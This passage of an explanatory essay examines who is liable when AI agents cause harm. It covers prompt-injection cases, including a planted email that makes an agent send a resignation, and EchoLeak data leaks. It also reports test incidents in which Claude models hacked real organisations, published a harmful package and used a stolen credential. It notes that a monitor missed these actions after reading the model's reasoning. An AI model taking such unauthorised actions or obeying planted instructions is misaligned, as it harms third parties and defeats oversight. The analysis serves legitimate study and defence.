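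Two weeks later, OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about Atlas, its web browser, and the agent built into it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained another model to look for attacks before criminals found them. In one test, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it had found and released the new version to all Atlas users.

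The same model can be much more vulnerable to attack in one product than in another. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests against an attacker that could adapt over 200 attempts. In a coding environment, every attempt failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these rates aren't current.

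They also show why a rate per attempt can mislead. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, the attacker would have succeeded within ten attempts in

1 − (1 − 0.178)^10 ≈ 86%

of cases. In fact it reached only 78.6% after 200, so the model seems to have resisted some attacks consistently. But an attacker who can send 200 emails doesn't need a high success rate on the first.

Even an attack success rate of zero may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests, but attacks adapted to each defence got through most of them more than 90% of the time.

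### A weak component or a badly designed product?

Suppose a model sometimes obeys planted instructions. If a company uses it in a translation tool that can only return text, an attacker could spoil a translation but not do much else. If another company gives the same model access to an inbox and permission to send email, the same weakness could expose everything in the inbox.

Under section 5 of the third Restatement, American law holds a component's supplier liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. Supplying a sound part for a product that someone else makes dangerous isn't enough. If courts treated models as components, an unfixable tendency to follow planted instructions would usually be a limitation of the model, but a defect in a product that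 gives the model more power than it needs.

The distinction helps a developer less when it also sells the agent, as OpenAI does with Atlas. Models differ in how well they resist these attacks, so a developer that skipped well-known training against them could be supplying a defective component. A developer that trains and advertises a model for unsupervised work would find it hard to say that it had no part in how others use the model.

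OpenAI says it wants people to trust its agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Although this is a goal rather than a promise, a plaintiff's lawyer would quote it to show what consumers expect. The company also advises users to stay logged out of websites where they can, and not to ask the agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. But handling email is much of the reason to have an agent, so OpenAI could hardly call such a request unforeseeable misuse.

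David C's advice is stricter. He writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it can't tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution. Comment k's allowance for unavoidably unsafe products supports a similar conclusion.

### What do security teams accept as a bug?

Companies that pay outsiders to report security flaws mostly decide which weaknesses count by their consequences. Google opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, with a top reward of $20,000 before bonuses. It pays for reports of "rogue actions", in which an attacker gets an AI product to change a victim's account or data, and of leaks of private information. It doesn't pay people for getting a model to write something forbidden or untrue. Google asks users to report those problems through the product, because fixing them requires studying many reports over a long time.

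Microsoft similarly treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability if it exposes another person's data or acts on that person's behalf, and rates it as more severe if the victim doesn't have to click on anything. It excludes injections that affect only the person who typed them.

Security flaws can also receive a number in the CVE catalogue, a public list that companies use to track what they need to fix. The vendor often assigns the number itself. The catalogue's rules define a vulnerability partly as a condition that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, a vendor can't avoid this definition just by narrowing its specification.

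In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. An outsider could have extracted private data by sending an email, even if nobody clicked on it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers. The CVE covers one way of getting data out of one product, so Microsoft could fix EchoLeak even though the model inside Copilot, like every other language model, could still follow planted instructions.

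The line between a known weakness and a defect isn't always clear to the people who apply it. In October 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that planted instructions could make Claude send a user's files to an attacker. Anthropic closed the report within about an hour because it considered the problem a model safety issue outside the scope of its bug programme. Its documentation already warned of the risk and told users to watch what Claude was doing. A few days later the company said that such leaks were in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake.

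In April 2026 the firm OX Security argued that Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools left many products open to attack. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was by design and that the products' developers were responsible for checking what they passed to it. That may be a fair way to divide the work, but "by design" only means that the standard behaved as planned, which was also true of Autosteer on US-27A.

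Bug bounty programmes are an imperfect guide to liability. A company may exclude a dangerous problem because a bounty is a poor way to fix it. The programmes also focus on attacks, so most would not cover the deletion of Lemkin's database, which the agent carried out with no attacker involved.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Security engineers follow the principle of *least privilege*, giving a program only the permissions its task requires. David C passes on a version for language models, in which a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. A stranger who emails you can't open your files or send messages in your name, so an agent shouldn't be able to do these things while it reads the stranger's email. Ordinary software can enforce this limit even if the model is completely fooled. But the limit rules out useful tasks, such as answering a customer's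 question from the company's files.

Confirmation keeps more of those tasks. Take an invented email assistant with a million users. Attackers send a malicious email to 10,000 of them each year, and the assistant obeys 2% of these emails, at an average loss of $5,000. The yearly loss is

10,000 × 2% × $5,000 = $1 million

Suppose the assistant asked before writing to any new address, and this prevented 80% of the loss, or $800,000. If each user writes to 20 new addresses a year and each interruption costs 3 cents' worth of attention, the burden is

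1,000,000 × 20 × $0.03 = $600,000

Leaving out the confirmation is then a defect under the risk-utility test. But asking each user to confirm all 1,000 emails they send in a year would cost $30 million, so the maker has to choose which actions to interrupt. The best candidates are actions that are unusual or impossible to undo.

If a better model obeyed only 1% of the malicious emails, the confirmation would save $400,000 and no longer be worth its cost. A maker could then reasonably remove it, at least until attackers noticed and sent more emails.

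A more ambitious design uses software outside the model to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major publications on this approach, from 2025. In their system, CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request. If the user asks it to send Bob the document he wanted at the last meeting, this model writes a short program to find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. A second model, which has no tools, extracts those details from the notes. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.

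A planted sentence in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the notes. It might still change Bob's address, but before sending anything, the software checks a rule, for example that a document may go only to people who already have access to it. If the address fails the check, the software blocks the email or asks the user.

On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents that handle things like email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is about one-twelfth fewer tasks, which seems a modest loss for an agent that can move money. CaMeL also needs someone to write its rules, and a planted sentence can still make a summary false.

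How much CaMeL reduces performance depends on the product. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has to see each page before it can choose where to click, which makes it hard to write the whole program in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance. An injured person could fairly present CaMeL as a reasonable alternative design for an email assistant, but would have much more trouble doing so for an agent like this. CaMeL would also be no help in a claim over an assistant sold in 2024, before anyone had published the design.

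### Real companies in a simulated exercise

Anthropic's security tests show what can happen when the limits outside a model fail. In these exercises, a model tries to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the Claude models to the internet. In several runs, they broke into the systems of real organisations.

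At first, Anthropic mostly blamed the test set-up. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' training. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular, the partner that built the tests, could have checked the internet connection beforehand and watched the logs more closely.

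By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its mind. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company also regretted drawing such firm conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers then reran it from points midway through the incident, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

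Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. None of the original prompts had stated which systems were off limits, and this result suggests that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm.

The evidence supports blaming both the set-up and the models. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident that a misconfiguration can't explain. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

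Models also behaved differently in the same set-up. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. A plaintiff could cite the newer models as evidence that a safer one was possible, although they came later. The rates are probably too high, because the software running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models also caused severe harm only after concluding, correctly in this test, that something about the situation was fake.

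One of Anthropic's monitoring systems had the same weakness as a user who relies on an agent's own report. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. Customers have other protections, and Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

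The affected organisations might have trouble bringing a product liability claim, whatever the models' faults. Product liability law applies to companies that sell or distribute products, and Anthropic was testing these models for its own purposes. A negligence claim over the missing isolation and monitoring would probably be easier and could name both Anthropic and Irregular.

### Model maker, app builder or user?

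In an ordinary product, one company may have trained the model, another built the app, and a user chosen the task and permissions. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes how American law might divide responsibility among them. If the agent is a product, an injured person can sue any company in the supply chain. If it is more like a service, courts ask whether people took reasonable care. A business that gives a task to an unsuitable agent could then be liable for failing to supervise it or for choosing it badly, much like an employer who hires an unqualified driver.

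Economists often recommend putting liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Gabison and Xian note that users may be poorly placed to spot an agent's defects, or unable to do anything about them. Developers reply that they can't predict how people will use their agents, and they would prefer to divide the risk by contract. The app builder is probably in the best position to prevent an unconfirmed payment, since it can add a confirmation step without retraining the model. If the harm occurs because the model is unusually easy to fool, the model's developer is in the best position to prevent it. A contract between the app builder and the developer can settle which of them finally pays, but it doesn't bind a stranger whose data the agent leaks.

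American courts also generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. A stolen payment may well count as one, and a deleted database might too. Customers would then have to rely on their contract, which often limits what they can recover.

Several bills would change who is liable for AI agents. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the AI LEAD Act defines "deployer" broadly enough to include someone who runs an AI system for personal use. A model state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI-risk nonprofit, would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered it. The law would also allow joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect full damages from any responsible company. Developers would very likely argue that an app builder alters a model by connecting it to a bank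 account, even though the model's parameters stay the same.

Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence or a defect, so the difference between a limitation and a defect would no longer matter in those cases. Ramakrishnan (2026) keeps the concept of a defect but proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for models that act as a human wrongdoer would or defy legitimate expectations of safety. Mythos 5's conduct would seem to qualify. But Ramakrishnan thinks liability alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse, because society depends on developers to discover these risks. He therefore also calls for regulation before release.

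The SAFE AI Act is the most direct response in Congress to incidents like Anthropic's. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other firms (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A later discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

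Such a rule could help the organisations that Claude entered, since they were third parties and Anthropic hadn't intended the intrusions. It would do less for someone like Lemkin, who was Replit's customer. It is less clear whether the rule would cover prompt injection, because the attacker intends the action even though the developer doesn't. Wu reports that Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act also addresses harm from agents, mainly to third parties.

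Europe's new product liability directive covers the makers of components as well as finished products, so a model's developer and the builder of an app that uses it could both be liable for the same harm. The EU has withdrawn the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. The recent incidents also raise the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a company has put anything on the market.

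No court appears to have decided whether a weakness to prompt injection is a product defect, but some have addressed related questions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a company whose software screens job applicants could be sued for discrimination as the employers' legal agent, so employers who use outside software aren't necessarily the only defendants. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

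In March 2026 another federal judge in California ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had given the agent permission, but Amazon hadn't, and the judge thought Amazon would probably win on that point. An appeals court soon paused the order.
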